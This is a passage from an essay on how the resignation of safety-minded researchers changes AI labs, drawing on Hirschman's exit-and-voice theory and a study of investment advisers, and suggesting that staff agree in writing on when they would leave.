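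Departures also change who is left. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a reckless release, and 20 of those 30 resign. Objectors then make up 10 of the remaining 80. If the lab picks five researchers at random to review a release, the chance that at least one would object falls from about 84% to about 50%. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality often leave first, so an organization loses the members most likely to complain. Alameda lost its most cautious managers this way in 2018.

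Kowaleski and colleagues' study of investment advisers offers some evidence from real workplaces. It found that advisers who had passed the exam that covered more ethics were more likely to leave employers involved in scandals, and that their departures predicted later scandals. The departures may have made things worse, or the advisers may have seen trouble coming. Either way, directors who learn that several careful people have quit should find out why.

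Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at Anthropic, in which people who think the race may end in disaster concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. If many people left, that mood could lift or deepen. Staff who aren't ready to leave could instead agree with each other, in writing, on what would make them go. In 2023, OpenAI's employees brought back their chief executive within days by threatening to leave together, and the same threat could delay a release.
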